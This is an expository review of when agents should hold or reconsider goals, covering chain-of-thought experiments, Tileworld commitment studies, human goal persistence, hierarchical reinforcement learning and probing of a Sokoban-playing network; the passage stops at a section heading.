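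Filler tokens are a useful control because they give the model extra positions without any intermediate results. They sometimes help, since a longer input lets each layer do more work in parallel. He and colleagues argue that they can't help with problems that need more sequential steps, because they add positions to a pass but no layers.

Their experiments also distinguish the effect of a stored goal from that of stored results. When they erased a chain, they left the question in place, so the model still had a description of what it was supposed to find. It lost only its intermediate results, and on the rotation task that was enough to reduce it to guessing. Their theorem also covers replacing the chain with a second copy of the question. If the steps have to happen one after another, repeating the goal does not make up for the missing steps.

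On the AIME problems, the researchers had Qwen3-32B answer from only the first part of each chain of thought. Given a quarter, a half and three quarters of the chain, it correctly answered 13, 33 and 60 per cent of the 2024 problems. The part they kept already stated the answer for 16, 38 and 68 per cent of them. Shuffling the sentences of a complete chain changed accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, but shuffling individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain. By the end, the model seems to get its answer mostly from a sentence that states the result.

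These tests apply to the moment of answering, so they can't show that goals play no part in writing the chain of thought. A line such as "now try the case where n is even" sets a subgoal that may direct the next hundred tokens before becoming irrelevant. The question can also drop out of view, as in habryka's example. A model that then restates the problem is carrying a goal forward, and without that goal the partial results might be useless.

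Memory carries results from one pass to the next without increasing how much planning fits in any one pass. It may store a partial result instead of a goal. For example, a courier in a building with one-way doors could store only a list of the rooms it has ruled out, because the address is still printed on its parcel.

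## When keeping a goal beats reconsidering it

A target that took many passes to choose is also worth storing, because the agent then doesn't have to choose again at every step. But if the world changes, the agent may go on pursuing a target that is no longer the best one. How long it should keep a target depends on how much computation it takes to choose again and how quickly targets go out of date.

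### A simple cost model

A small model, meant only as an illustration, makes the trade-off exact. Suppose that choosing a target costs c, that the best target changes with a small probability h at each step, and that an agent with an out-of-date target loses d per step until its next review. If it reviews every m steps, deliberation costs c/m per step. The best target changes about hm times between reviews. On average this happens halfway through the interval, so each change costs the agent d for about m/2 steps. That makes hdm²/2 per interval, or hdm/2 per step, and the total cost per step is about:

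c/m + hdm/2

The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which happens at m = √(2c/hd). With c = 4, h = 0.02 and d = 1, the agent should review every 20 steps, which gives a total of 0.4 per step. Reviewing at every step raises the total to about 4, ten times as much. The interval doesn't have to be exact, since reviewing every 10 or 40 steps gives a total of only 0.5. If the world changes four times as fast, the best interval halves to 10 steps.

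The formula works only when the best target rarely changes. A newly chosen target stays the best one for about 1/h steps, so a review saves at most d/h on average. With c = 4 and d = 1, a review loses more than it saves if the best target changes more often than every four steps. The agent then does better to keep whatever target it has.

The model also assumes that the agent reviews at fixed intervals without knowing whether anything has changed. If a signal that took no computation to check showed when the target had gone out of date, the agent would need to deliberate only about once every 50 steps, and its cost would fall from 0.4 to 0.08 per step. Much of the research on commitment is about finding signals of this kind that take little computation to check.

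### Commitment in Tileworld

Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced Tileworld in 1990 as a test for agents in changing surroundings. An agent moves around a grid with obstacles and earns points by putting tiles into holes, which appear and disappear at rates the experimenter sets. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler version without tiles, in which the agent scores by reaching a hole. The agent always knows where the holes are without having to look for them, and it plans a route to one hole at a time. Kinny and Georgeff compared agents that replanned after every step, after every four steps, or only after finishing a plan.

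In slowly changing grids, the agent that finished its plans did best because it spent the least time planning. In grids that changed very quickly, the agent that replanned after every step did best. The time needed to make a plan also matters. Suppose a hole is 12 steps away, each step takes one tick, and each plan takes two. An agent that plans once arrives after 14 ticks. One that replans every four steps makes three plans and takes 18 ticks, and one that replans at every step takes 36. If the hole closes after 16 ticks, only the agent that plans once reaches it.

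But if the hole closes when the agents have taken just two steps, the committed agent walks ten more steps to an empty cell. The agent that replans every four steps wastes two, and the one that replans at every step wastes none. When Kinny and Georgeff let the committed agent replan if its target hole vanished, it did best at every rate of change, because it avoided the pointless walks that had hurt it in fast-changing worlds and still planned far less often than the others. Applying this exception took almost no time because the agent could see immediately whether the hole was there. The agent could still walk past a nearer hole that had just opened, but replanning at every step to find such holes takes a lot of computation.

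In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld. Tiles and holes now had shapes, and matching them earned extra points. The agent burned fuel faster the more tiles it carried, so it sometimes had to visit a gas station. Pollack and her collaborators had added these features because the original game gave an agent very little to deliberate about. Her agents used the compatibility filter she had designed with Bratman and Israel, including its override. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 ticks for each combination.

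The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate of change, and the difference was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest rates. In the slowest world, scores varied widely because an agent could sometimes complete every task. In the fastest, both agents failed at nearly everything. Commitment helped most at moderate rates of change. Past a certain point, making an agent more or less committed had no further effect.

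The cost model predicts that commitment helps most in the slowest world, where nearly every review is wasted. Pollack's results differ because the model's least committed agent deliberates at every step, even when nothing has happened. Pollack's least committed agent deliberated only when it noticed a change, so it rarely wasted time in a slow world. As changes became more frequent, it had more options to consider and less time to act on them. She suggests that at still higher rates, missed opportunities began to offset the benefit of commitment, because the committed agent could complete only a small share of the available tasks and ignoring a good one therefore mattered more.

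She found no rate of change at which the least committed agent won, whereas Kinny and Georgeff's most cautious agent had won in worlds that changed very quickly. Her committed agent could override its filter when a new option looked important enough, which may explain the difference.

### Commitment against a prepared policy

These experiments compare degrees of commitment with one another, so they can't show how far the best agent falls short of an ideal one. In *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, Simari and Parsons tried to measure this gap by treating the simplified Tileworld as a Markov decision process. An optimal policy for that process gives the best move in every state, so an agent following it doesn't need commitment.

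Solving the problem exactly is difficult because there are so many states. Each state combines the agent's position with a list of which cells contain holes, so an n-by-n grid has n² × 2^(n²) states. A 4-by-4 grid has about a million states, and a 5-by-5 grid has 839 million, which was roughly the most that computers of the time could solve exactly. A 7-by-7 grid has nearly 3 × 10¹⁶.

For the 7-by-7 grid, Simari and Parsons therefore had to use approximations. One included only the three holes nearest the agent, which cut the number of states to just under a million. Another, the "moving window", combined the solutions of four overlapping 4-by-4 grids with the agent in the middle. They compared these policies with a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent written by Martijn Schut, which commits to a hole and decides when to reconsider. The three-hole policy did best. It beat the BDI agent even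 when the BDI agent's planning took no time, so its advantage can't have come only from having its actions computed in advance. It presumably also chose better holes, since it could take three into account at once while the BDI agent planned for one.

On a 20-by-20 grid the result reversed. The BDI agent needed two time steps to make each plan, but it did far better than the approximate policies when the world changed slowly, and never did worse. This is an advantage for agents that work out their targets as they go, because nobody can prepare a complete policy for a world that size. It is weaker evidence for commitment itself, because the moving-window agent could see only three cells in each direction, while the BDI agent could see the whole grid. A fairer test of commitment would have included an agent that saw the whole grid and chose its target afresh at every step. Simari and Parsons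 call their results preliminary and their approximations somewhat crude.

### Rules for reconsidering

An agent that reviews its goal at fixed intervals decides when to review without considering what has happened since the last review. It can do better by checking whether there is a reason to review, as long as the check takes much less computation than the review.

Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, treat deliberation as one more action that the agent can choose. Before each step, the agent estimates how much better its next action would be if it deliberated first, and how much it would lose by taking the time to do so. It deliberates if the gain is larger than the loss and otherwise carries out the next step of its plan. They report that an agent with this rule outperformed agents with fixed policies in Tileworld. But the agent has to know in advance how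 often and in what ways its world tends to change, which they acknowledge is a demanding assumption.

A version of the rule that Schut developed with other colleagues shows how rough such estimates can be. The agent divides the average distance from its position to the cells of the grid by the number of holes that have opened since it last deliberated. If the result is larger than the distance to its target, it keeps the target. Suppose the target is six steps away and the average distance is ten. If one hole has opened, the result is ten and the agent keeps its target, but if two have opened, the result is five and it deliberates. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, objects that this ignores how many points the holes are worth and how close the new ones are. He also doubts that it counts as reasoning about reasoning in any interesting sense, since the agent only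 runs a simple test on its surroundings.

Pollack and Ringuette had used an even simpler test, in which an agent reconsiders if a new hole is worth more than its current target by at least a set number of points. This test takes little computation, but it is specific to the game and can fail in slight variations of it. Suppose an agent has 95 points, wants to reach 100 as soon as possible, and is heading for a distant hole worth 20. A five-point hole that opens beside the agent would bring it to 100 points sooner, but the test ignores that hole because it is worth less than the target. Comparing the overall desirability of the two options would solve this problem, but Cariani points out that deliberation consists mostly of working out overall desirability, so the test would save very little computation.

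His own proposal is to break desirability into the factors that determine it and compare only those the agent can know with little or no effort. The agent deliberates about an option it would normally filter out if that option beats the current one on any of these factors by more than that factor's threshold. It may still keep the current option after deliberating.

Suppose a Tileworld agent is heading for a 5-point hole 12 steps away, and it deliberates about a new hole only if that hole offers 3 extra points or is 6 steps closer. A 9-point hole 40 steps away would make it deliberate, because it is worth 4 points more, though the agent would probably decide to ignore it. A 6-point hole 8 steps away would not make it deliberate, because it is only 1 point and 4 steps better, even though it offers 0.75 points per step compared with 0.42 for the current target. A rule that checks each factor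 separately can therefore miss an option that is moderately better on several. Cariani accepts that any filter will make mistakes. He allows designers to add other factors, such as whether a hole would complete the agent's total, but they would have to foresee which ones matter. He hasn't tested the proposal in simulations and says such tests are urgently needed.

### When people persist too long

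People keep their goals even when reconsidering takes little effort. In the restaurant experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the students only had to compare two distances on a small map, yet most of them kept to their first choice after it had become the worse one. In other games in the series, players avoided paths that would have kept both destinations open, and they committed to a distant destination before they had reached a nearer one. The instructions never mentioned commitment, so the players persisted without being told to.

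Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, found the same persistence in people who played alone in a private room and could earn a bonus for efficiency. It was stronger when another player, a person or a computer program, was pursuing its own goal on the same board, and also when somebody merely sat behind the participant reading a book. The person with the book didn't make the distances harder to compare, so the desire to save mental effort is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

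In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (2024), Holton, Grohn and colleagues designed a game in which switching is sometimes clearly right. Players fill a net with octopus, crab or fish, and they earn a reward only when it is full. The net can hold only one kind at a time, so switching means emptying it. Every trial, the screen shows how much of each kind is on offer. Suppose a net holds 100 units and a player has collected 60 units of crab. If each trial now offers 5 units of crab or 25 of fish, finishing with crab takes eight more trials, while starting again with fish takes four. The offers drift and occasionally jump, so the player also has to guess how long a good one will last.

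The researchers compared 30 people with a program that simulated many possible futures and picked the option likely to fill the net fastest. The program predicted people's choices better than simpler rules did, but people were more reluctant than the program to switch, and this reluctance grew as the net filled. Near the end, they responded much less to improvements in the other offers but remained more sensitive to a fall in their current one. Their attention changed in a similar way. In a memory task between choices, they recalled where a picture of their current catch had flashed up more quickly and accurately than where the other two had. People whose recall most favored the current catch also tended to persist the most.

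Performing worse than the program is not necessarily a mistake, because the program is not penalized for running simulations. A second experiment, with 23 brain-damaged patients, gives better evidence on whether the persistence was useful. Five of them had damage in a particular part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region in the lower middle of the front of the brain. These five persisted less, filled their nets faster than the other patients, and did no worse than healthy people of the same age. They didn't choose more randomly than the others, so they seem to have switched at sensible moments. The group is very small, and the comparison of their speed was a follow-up analysis, but the result suggests that most people's extra persistence didn't help them in this game.

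In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue that persistence that loses points in a short game can be a good habit over a lifetime, where information is hard to get and other people depend on what we do. They also suggest a procedure that takes little effort and would produce the pattern in the fishing game. An agent monitors its current goal against a stored standard, such as its usual rate of progress, and looks at alternatives only when the goal falls below it. Animals searching for food do roughly this when they leave a patch that yields less than their estimate of the average for the area. Kinny and Georgeff's committed agent did something similar when it replanned only because its hole had vanished. The procedure makes both the animals and the agent slow to notice a much better option.

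Reluctance to waste past effort does not explain all persistence. In an experiment the same review describes, adults and children chose between two goals and learned only afterwards how much effort each would take. They tended to stick with their choice even when it turned out to require more effort than the other, although they had not yet put any effort into either.

### Saved computation and consistency

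Keeping a goal can help an agent because it avoids further deliberation, or because its actions fit together better. It is easy to confuse these benefits, since both make frequent reviews expensive. To see this in the cost model, suppose that each review also has a probability e of causing a needless switch, which wastes effort worth w. The cost per step becomes:

(c + ew)/m + hdm/2

Suppose deliberation carries no penalty, but a review causes a needless switch 20 per cent of the time, with a penalty of 20 per switch. Then ew = 4 and the best interval is again 20 steps. An observer who saw only how often the agent reviewed its target could not tell whether it was saving computation or avoiding needless switches.

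Keeping a goal can help an agent by saving time and computation or by preventing switches caused by estimation errors. An experimenter can distinguish these benefits by letting deliberation require no time or computation and checking whether commitment still helps. Under those conditions, a courier that misjudges its distances to two equally good parcels still arrives sooner on average if it keeps its first choice. More accurate estimates would remove that advantage, but a faster processor would not.

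The courier could also get most of the benefit while still reviewing its goal at every step. If it turns round only when the other parcel seems at least four cells nearer, its chance of turning round after the first step falls from about 24 per cent to less than 2 per cent. This rule saves no computation, but it still needs a stored goal, because the courier has to remember which parcel it is heading for to know which one to favour.

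People may also need protection from changes in their own preferences. Many prefer a larger, later reward when both rewards are far off, but switch to a smaller, earlier one when it is within reach. Psychologists describe this with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward of size A after a delay D is worth A/(1 + kD). Take k = 1 per hour, and suppose that a takeaway is worth 6 and a home-cooked dinner two hours later is worth 10. Ten hours before the takeaway, the values are 6/11, or about 0.55, and 10/13, or about 0.77, so the person prefers to cook. When the takeaway is available immediately, the values are 6 and about 3.3, so the person prefers the takeaway. More deliberation wouldn't help then, because the person would be deliberating with the altered preferences. An agent with a constant discount factor, like the ones in standard Markov decision processes, never reverses its preference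 in this way, so it doesn't need this protection.

Consistency can matter to other people as well. Holton and colleagues give the example of a cook who decides on lasagne and asks a housemate to buy the pasta sheets across town. If the cook then switches to curry, the housemate has wasted a trip. A cook who reconsidered from scratch that evening could take this into account and still choose lasagne, without any special attachment to her earlier decision. But she would have to remember what she had asked the housemate to buy.

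## What held subgoals add in reinforcement learning

An agent that is still learning may also benefit from holding a subgoal for many steps, because this may lead it to try different things and learn more from the results. *Hierarchical reinforcement learning* builds on this idea by dividing an agent into a part that sets subgoals and a part that pursues them. Such agents have solved tasks on which ordinary, or *flat*, agents made almost no progress. But a hierarchy changes several things at once, so its success doesn't show that the held subgoal was responsible.

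### A manager and a worker

In the usual design, a *manager* policy takes in the state and picks a subgoal, such as a location. A *worker* policy takes in the state and the subgoal and picks an action. The worker keeps the same subgoal for k steps before the manager picks another. Options work similarly, except that the manager picks from a fixed list of subpolicies.

Suppose k is 5 and the courier is 15 moves from its customer in a building full of walls. The manager picks a cell. After each move, the worker receives a reward of minus the courier's distance from that cell, whether or not the cell is on the way to the customer. After five moves, the manager receives the environment's reward for those moves, which is 1 if the courier delivered the parcel and 0 otherwise, and picks the next cell. If the manager picks a cell in a dead end, the worker can maximize its own reward while the manager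 receives none. The shortest delivery takes 15 decisions by the worker but only three by the manager.

The manager learns a value Q(s, w), an estimate of the reward that will follow if it sets subgoal w in state s. After each subgoal, training moves this estimate towards:

r₀ + r₁ + … + rₖ₋₁ + γQ(s', w')

The r terms are the world's rewards over the k steps, s' is the state at the end of them, and w' is the next subgoal. A flat agent normally learns from one step at a time, so training moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards r₀ + γQ(s', a'), where s' is now the state after one step and a' is the next action. It can also add up the rewards from several steps, as the manager does. These *multi-step rewards* are a useful control because they lengthen the learning step without adding subgoals.

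### Four possible benefits

Subgoals may improve exploration. An agent that steps left or right at random in a corridor typically ends up about 10 cells from its starting point after 100 steps. If it keeps each random direction for 10 steps, it typically ends up about 32 cells away, so it is more likely to find a distant reward.

A hierarchy also shortens *credit assignment*, the process of working out which earlier choices led to a reward. In one-step learning, each value estimate relies on the estimate for the next state, so errors can add up. If each step added an error of 0.01, the estimate 500 steps from the goal would be off by 5. If a hierarchy let each update span 50 steps, with the same error per update, the estimate would be off by 0.1.

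Subgoals also help with noise in long-range value estimates. Suppose reaching a goal or subgoal is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. When the goal is 500 steps away, a step in the right direction raises the value by only about 0.00007, and a small error in the network's estimate can hide the difference. When a subgoal is 10 steps away, a step toward it raises the value by about 0.009, more than 100 times as much.

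Finally, a hierarchy might produce behaviour that a flat policy could not represent. The classical theorem about when an agent can do without memory rules this out in principle if the agent sees both the full state and its final goal, and its score is a discounted sum of rewards. But a network of limited size may not be able to represent the best flat policy, so experiments are needed to test whether this limit matters in practice.

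### Exploration by a simulated robot

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested these explanations on four tasks for a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk through a U-shaped corridor in one task, push an obstacle out of its way in another, and push a small block to a target in the other two. Hierarchical agents did well, while flat agents made almost no progress in 10 million steps, even with multi-step rewards.

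The best hierarchical agent held each subgoal for 10 steps, and its manager learned from 10-step stretches of experience. Nachum and colleagues varied these two lengths separately. Training the manager on stretches longer than one step was crucial in two tasks, but beyond that the length made no consistent difference. Holding subgoals for longer while gathering experience tended to help in three tasks and had no effect in the corridor. Even when the manager picked a new subgoal at every step, the agent often made real progress, so holding subgoals can't explain the whole gap.

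The researchers then trained a flat agent on 70 per cent its own experience and 30 per cent the hierarchical agent's. With three-step rewards, it performed about as well as the hierarchical agent in three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor. A flat policy could therefore represent the necessary behaviour and learn it once another agent had done the exploring.

Two further methods explored without a manager. One switched at random between a flat policy that sought reward and another that headed for randomly chosen locations. The other switched at random among five flat policies that all sought reward. Each method matched the hierarchy on three of the four tasks. Both nearly always did better when they used the same policy for several steps instead of switching at every step.

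Persistence therefore helped the robot explore, even when what persisted wasn't a goal. The method with five policies kept only a record of which policy was in charge, and none of the five had a subgoal. The remaining benefit of hierarchical training came mostly from multi-step rewards. These conclusions apply to a few tasks and to subgoals that last a fixed number of steps. The successful methods also used a separate network for each policy, and they did worse when the researchers merged the networks into one with several outputs.

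### Learning from a fixed record

Better exploration can't explain a hierarchy's advantage in *offline* reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and gathers no experience of its own. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots on records of up to a billion steps, 1,000 times the usual number. The tasks were to rearrange eight cubes, solve two versions of a puzzle with buttons and lights, and steer a humanoid through a giant maze. None of four standard flat methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely at the cube task. Making the networks up to 35 times larger didn't fix this.

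To look for the cause, the researchers built a simulated combination lock with between 256 and 4,096 states in a row, where one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They compared one-step learning with 64-step learning, which reduces the longest lock from 4,096 links to 64. As the locks got longer, performance fell faster with one-step learning. Its successive estimates were about as consistent with each other as those from 64-step learning, but they were much further from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and different learning rates helped little, if at all. Neither agent had subgoals, so the difference came from shorter credit assignment alone.

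Multi-step rewards substantially improved a flat agent on many of the robot tasks, with no change to its network. Splitting the policy into a manager and a worker helped on a different set of tasks, and without this split it was hard to achieve any success with the eight cubes. Park and colleagues suggest that the split helps because the best action for a distant goal can depend on the layout of the whole maze. It may be easier to learn one function that picks a nearby subgoal and another that picks an action for reaching it. Their method, SHARSA, combines this split with multi-step rewards. Only SHARSA and a close variant made meaningful progress on all four tasks, though neither mastered them all.

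SHARSA doesn't need to hold its subgoals from one action to the next. In the published algorithm, the agent generates several candidate subgoals before every action, picks the one with the highest estimated value, chooses an action that leads towards it, and then discards the subgoal. The gain comes from using a subgoal within each decision. The networks built by Mao and colleagues similarly work through subgoals within a single pass and keep none of them.

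Learning from longer stretches also has a disadvantage. Suppose a recorded courier takes ten steps to reach a cell four steps away. One-step learning can in principle piece together the shorter route from useful moves elsewhere in the record, but ten-step learning counts the whole detour against the choice that began it. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal over short stretches. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three ways that shortening the horizon can make the best policy impossible to identify, so more data of the same kind would not necessarily help.

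### Training with subgoals and acting without them

If subgoals mainly help an agent learn, the agent should be able to do without them afterwards. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, tested this with offline agents. They started from HIQL, a hierarchical method that learns its value estimates by ordinary one-step learning, so its advantage over flat methods can't come from multi-step rewards.

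They first tested whether HIQL does well because nearby subgoals make it easier to tell good actions from bad ones. They trained a flat policy that judged each action by how much closer it brought the agent to a subgoal, rather than to the distant final goal. In a large maze, this policy reached the goal 55 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for a flat policy trained on the final goal and 90 per cent for HIQL. Clearer value estimates could therefore account for about half of HIQL's advantage.

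Zhou and Kao attribute the rest to the way HIQL uses its records. A worker trains on places that the recorded agent reached a few steps later, and the recorded actions are usually a good way to reach those places but often a poor way to reach distant ones. For example, a courier wandering around a building may walk fairly directly from each room to the next without taking a direct route to any distant room.

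Their new method, SAW, uses this in training but produces a flat policy. It first learns a value V(s, g) for each state s and final goal g. It then trains a worker to reach states a fixed number of steps ahead in the record, which is 25 in the mazes. Finally, it trains a flat policy, which sees only the current state and the final goal, to act as the worker would if it were heading for the recorded later state w. Each example has the weight:

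exp(β[V(w, g) − V(s, g)])

With β = 3, as in the mazes, a later state that raises the value by 1 gets about 20 times the weight of one that leaves it unchanged. The flat policy therefore learns mainly from stretches that lead towards its final goal. It also learns from the values of individual actions, but this matters mostly in shorter tasks. After training, the agent needs neither the worker nor any subgoals.

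The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded on some of the tasks.

| Task | Flat policy, no subgoals | Hierarchy (HIQL) | Flat policy trained with subgoals (SAW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 16 | 91 | 90 |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 0 | 65 | 73 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 2 | 49 | 46 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 0 | 12 | 35 |
| Robot arm with drawers, windows and buttons | 42 | 38 | 63 |

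Across 20 datasets, SAW was never more than three percentage points behind the hierarchy. The comparison with the other flat policy is harder to interpret, because SAW also uses extra network layers modelled on HIQL's, and these were critical in the mazes with walking robots. When the four-legged robot had to navigate the giant maze from camera images, HIQL succeeded 6 per cent of the time and SAW 10 per cent, while a flat method that estimates values differently succeeded 47 per cent of the time.

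Producing subgoals can even hurt performance. The humanoid's state has 69 numbers, and HIQL learned nothing useful when its manager had to predict complete states. HIQL uses compressed descriptions of its subgoals instead, but SAW performed worse when its worker used the same descriptions. A flat policy avoids this trade-off because it doesn't generate subgoals.

In these tasks, subgoals helped the agent learn, but it did not need them to act. The flat policy still had a goal representation, because it received a description of the final goal at every step. An agent given its goal only once would have to remember it, however it was trained.

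### Subgoals that a network learns to hold

In the methods described so far, researchers chose what could count as a subgoal and how many steps it covered. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, let a network learn both. They began by training a model to predict the actions of agents that were visiting coloured cells in a particular order. The data didn't include the agents' goals. They then froze the model and added a *metacontroller*, a second network that steers the first by changing its activations about halfway through its layers. A code z determines how it changes them:

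zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁

Here z̃ₜ is a newly proposed code and βₜ is a switch with a value between 0 and 1. At 0 the metacontroller keeps the old code, and at 1 it replaces the old code with z̃ₜ. Training did not explicitly penalise switching, but after training, the switch stayed near 0 while the agent headed for one target and jumped close to 1 when the target changed. The codes corresponded to instructions such as "go to blue", and they worked in new layouts.

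The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a policy that chooses these codes. In the 7-by-7 grid, the agent had to visit 12 colours in order, twice as many as in the model's training tasks, and earned a reward only for completing the whole sequence. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the model's individual actions failed because the model completed the sequence by chance only about once in a million attempts. Learning to choose codes led to a high success rate both on the grid and with a simulated four-legged robot.

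The most relevant comparison is with a metacontroller whose switch stayed at 1, so it replaced its code at every step. It also started with a relatively high success rate, which suggests that its codes were good enough for exploration, but it failed to learn the task in a million attempts. When an attempt succeeds, this kind of learning reinforces every choice in it, including those that made no difference. On the grid, an agent that holds each code until it has finished a subgoal makes about six choices, since each subgoal covers two colours. An agent that chooses afresh at every step can make up to 100, so it is much harder to tell which of them mattered.

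Here persistence itself seems to produce much of the gain by making credit assignment easier. The evidence is imperfect because the metacontroller that always switched had also learned its codes under that rule, so those codes may have been less useful. Persistence also helps only if the code being held corresponds to a useful part of the task. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the model and the metacontroller together instead of freezing the model, the metacontroller usually switched once at the start and then kept the same code, and reinforcement learning had almost no success.

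The agents also needed some memory with or without the metacontroller, because their observations didn't show which colours they had already visited. The experiment tested learning, so it doesn't show whether the finished agent still needs to hold its codes or whether a method like SAW could train a flat policy to replace it. Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution about how far the results extend beyond such controlled tasks.

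### Updating a subgoal too often or too rarely

*When to Re-Plan* (Chadha, 2026) studies how long a network should hold a subgoal while it reasons. It extends the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which solves puzzles by repeatedly updating a fast internal state and a slow one. The network trains on puzzles with known answers and doesn't act in a world, so this is not reinforcement learning. In Subgoal-Augmented HRM, the slow part sets a subgoal, which is a direction of change that influences the next P updates of the fast state. Training adds a penalty of 1 minus the cosine of the angle between this direction and the overall change in the fast state during those updates. The subgoal need not correspond to any outcome in the puzzle.

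Chadha trained the network on puzzles that require working out a rule for transforming coloured grids. Its prediction error, or loss, was 1.640 without subgoals, 1.674 with a new subgoal at every update, and 1.638 with one every two updates. The loss fell to 1.544 with a new subgoal every three updates and stayed between 1.544 and 1.590 for intervals of up to eight updates. Chadha concludes that a subgoal has to persist to be useful and that holding it slightly too long does less harm than changing it too often.

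The evidence for this is weaker than those figures suggest. Over five runs with a period of three, the average loss was 1.595, with a standard deviation of 0.045, so 1.544 was a favourable result. The worst run reached 1.662, higher than the loss without subgoals. The differences between periods of three and eight are about as large as the variation between runs, so they can't show when a subgoal becomes too old. The figures are also for the training puzzles. On separate puzzles, the loss was 2.308 with subgoals and 2.316 without.

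A further experiment replaced the learned directions with random ones. With the penalty at twice its best weight and a period of four, the loss was 1.327 with learned directions, 1.230 with random ones and 1.227 with no subgoals. The learned directions clearly affected the network, but at this weight they made it worse. The comparison was not repeated at the lower weight, where subgoals had seemed to help.

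The size of the penalty may also explain why changing the subgoal at every update did badly. Training adds up the penalty for every subgoal, so a network that sets one at each update incurs it about four times as often as a network that sets one every four updates. Both networks used a weight of 0.05, but the total weight for the first was roughly what the second would have had at 0.20. When Chadha varied the weight for networks that set a subgoal every four updates, values of 0.20 or more made them worse than having no subgoals. The poor result could therefore come from too strong a penalty instead of too little persistence. Repeating the experiment with the weight reduced in proportion to the number of subgoals would help to distinguish these explanations.

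## Whether goals can be found inside trained networks

When researchers build a network with a place for subgoals, they know where to look for them. Ordinary training doesn't set aside a place for goals, so a goal, if the network has one, could be anywhere among thousands or millions of activations. Researchers have searched for goals in game-playing networks and, more recently, in a language model. They have reported three kinds of findings, which are easy to confuse.

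A *represented target* is an outcome that some activations specify, such as the cell a courier robot is heading for. A *represented plan* is a sequence of future moves, such as "left, left, up". A *replaceable goal* is a represented target that passes the full intervention test, meaning that an engineer can overwrite it and the agent will competently pursue the new outcome. A robot could represent the plan "left, left, up" without separately representing where those moves lead. It could also represent its target without that representation affecting where it goes.

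### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read specific information from a network's activations. A linear probe has a list of weights for each possible answer. It multiplies each activation by the matching weight, adds up the results and picks the answer with the highest total. Suppose a probe uses two activations from a robot's network, with values 0.9 and 0.2. If the weights for "left" are 2 and −1, and those for "right" are −1 and 3, the totals are 1.6 and −0.3, so the probe picks "left".

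A probe can succeed by computing the answer itself, even if the network has not. For example, if the address is visible in the robot's camera image, a large enough probe could learn to read it even if the robot never does. Researchers therefore keep probes small and train a second probe on the raw input for comparison. If the second probe is just as accurate, the first probe's success is no evidence that the network has extracted the address.

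A network may also encode information that it doesn't use. Suppose that during training, all parcels for the north side of a building came in blue boxes. A probe trained to predict whether the robot will go north might rely on activations that encode the colour blue, and it would be right nearly every time, even if the robot steers only by the address. In that case, the robot would still go to the same door if an engineer changed those activations.

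Changing activations therefore gives stronger evidence than reading them, because it shows whether behaviour depends on them. But a change in behaviour does not by itself show that the activations encode a goal. Every agent has activations near its output that encode its next move, and overwriting those can make it turn left without affecting its goal.

### A network that learned to plan

The most thoroughly studied example is a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. In the usual version, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

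Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether an agent could learn to plan if nobody gave it the rules of its world or built a search into it. Their design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is a recurrent network laid out like the board. Each square has its own activations, and small grids of weights called *kernels* update every square from its neighbours. The standard version has three layers and runs through all three of them three times before each move. Each run is a *tick*. If i is the encoded picture of the board, s the network's internal state and f one tick, then a move involves computing:

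sₜ = f(f(f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ)

This gives the network nine rounds of sequential computation per move. It also has memory, because it starts each move from sₜ₋₁, its state at the end of the previous move.

After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99 per cent of ordinary test levels. A deep network without memory solved 96 per cent, and an agent with a built-in procedure for simulating future moves solved 84 per cent. The DRC had trained on levels with four boxes, and its success rate fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven.

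Most ordinary levels don't require memory. To find harder ones, Guez and colleagues trained a small DRC, with one layer and one tick, and erased its memory after every move. It still solved about 95 per cent of ordinary levels. They then generated new levels and kept those that this network failed ten times in a row, calling these levels "medium". They better test what memory adds.

When the researchers made trained DRCs stand still for up to ten moves at the start of a level, the networks solved about 5 per cent more of the medium levels. The board doesn't change while the agent stands still, so a network without memory would repeat the same computation. The improvement must come from something the DRC carries over between moves. A simpler recurrent network, without the board-shaped layout, did not benefit from the extra time.

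*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that in a retrained DRC, the benefit of extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. The benefit then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, presumably because the network learned to solve many of those without extra time. The agent also gains thinking time by walking in circles before it touches a box. Each step lowers its reward by 0.1 and solving the level adds 10, so five extra steps are worthwhile if they raise its chance of success by 5 percentage points.

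### Reading and changing the plan

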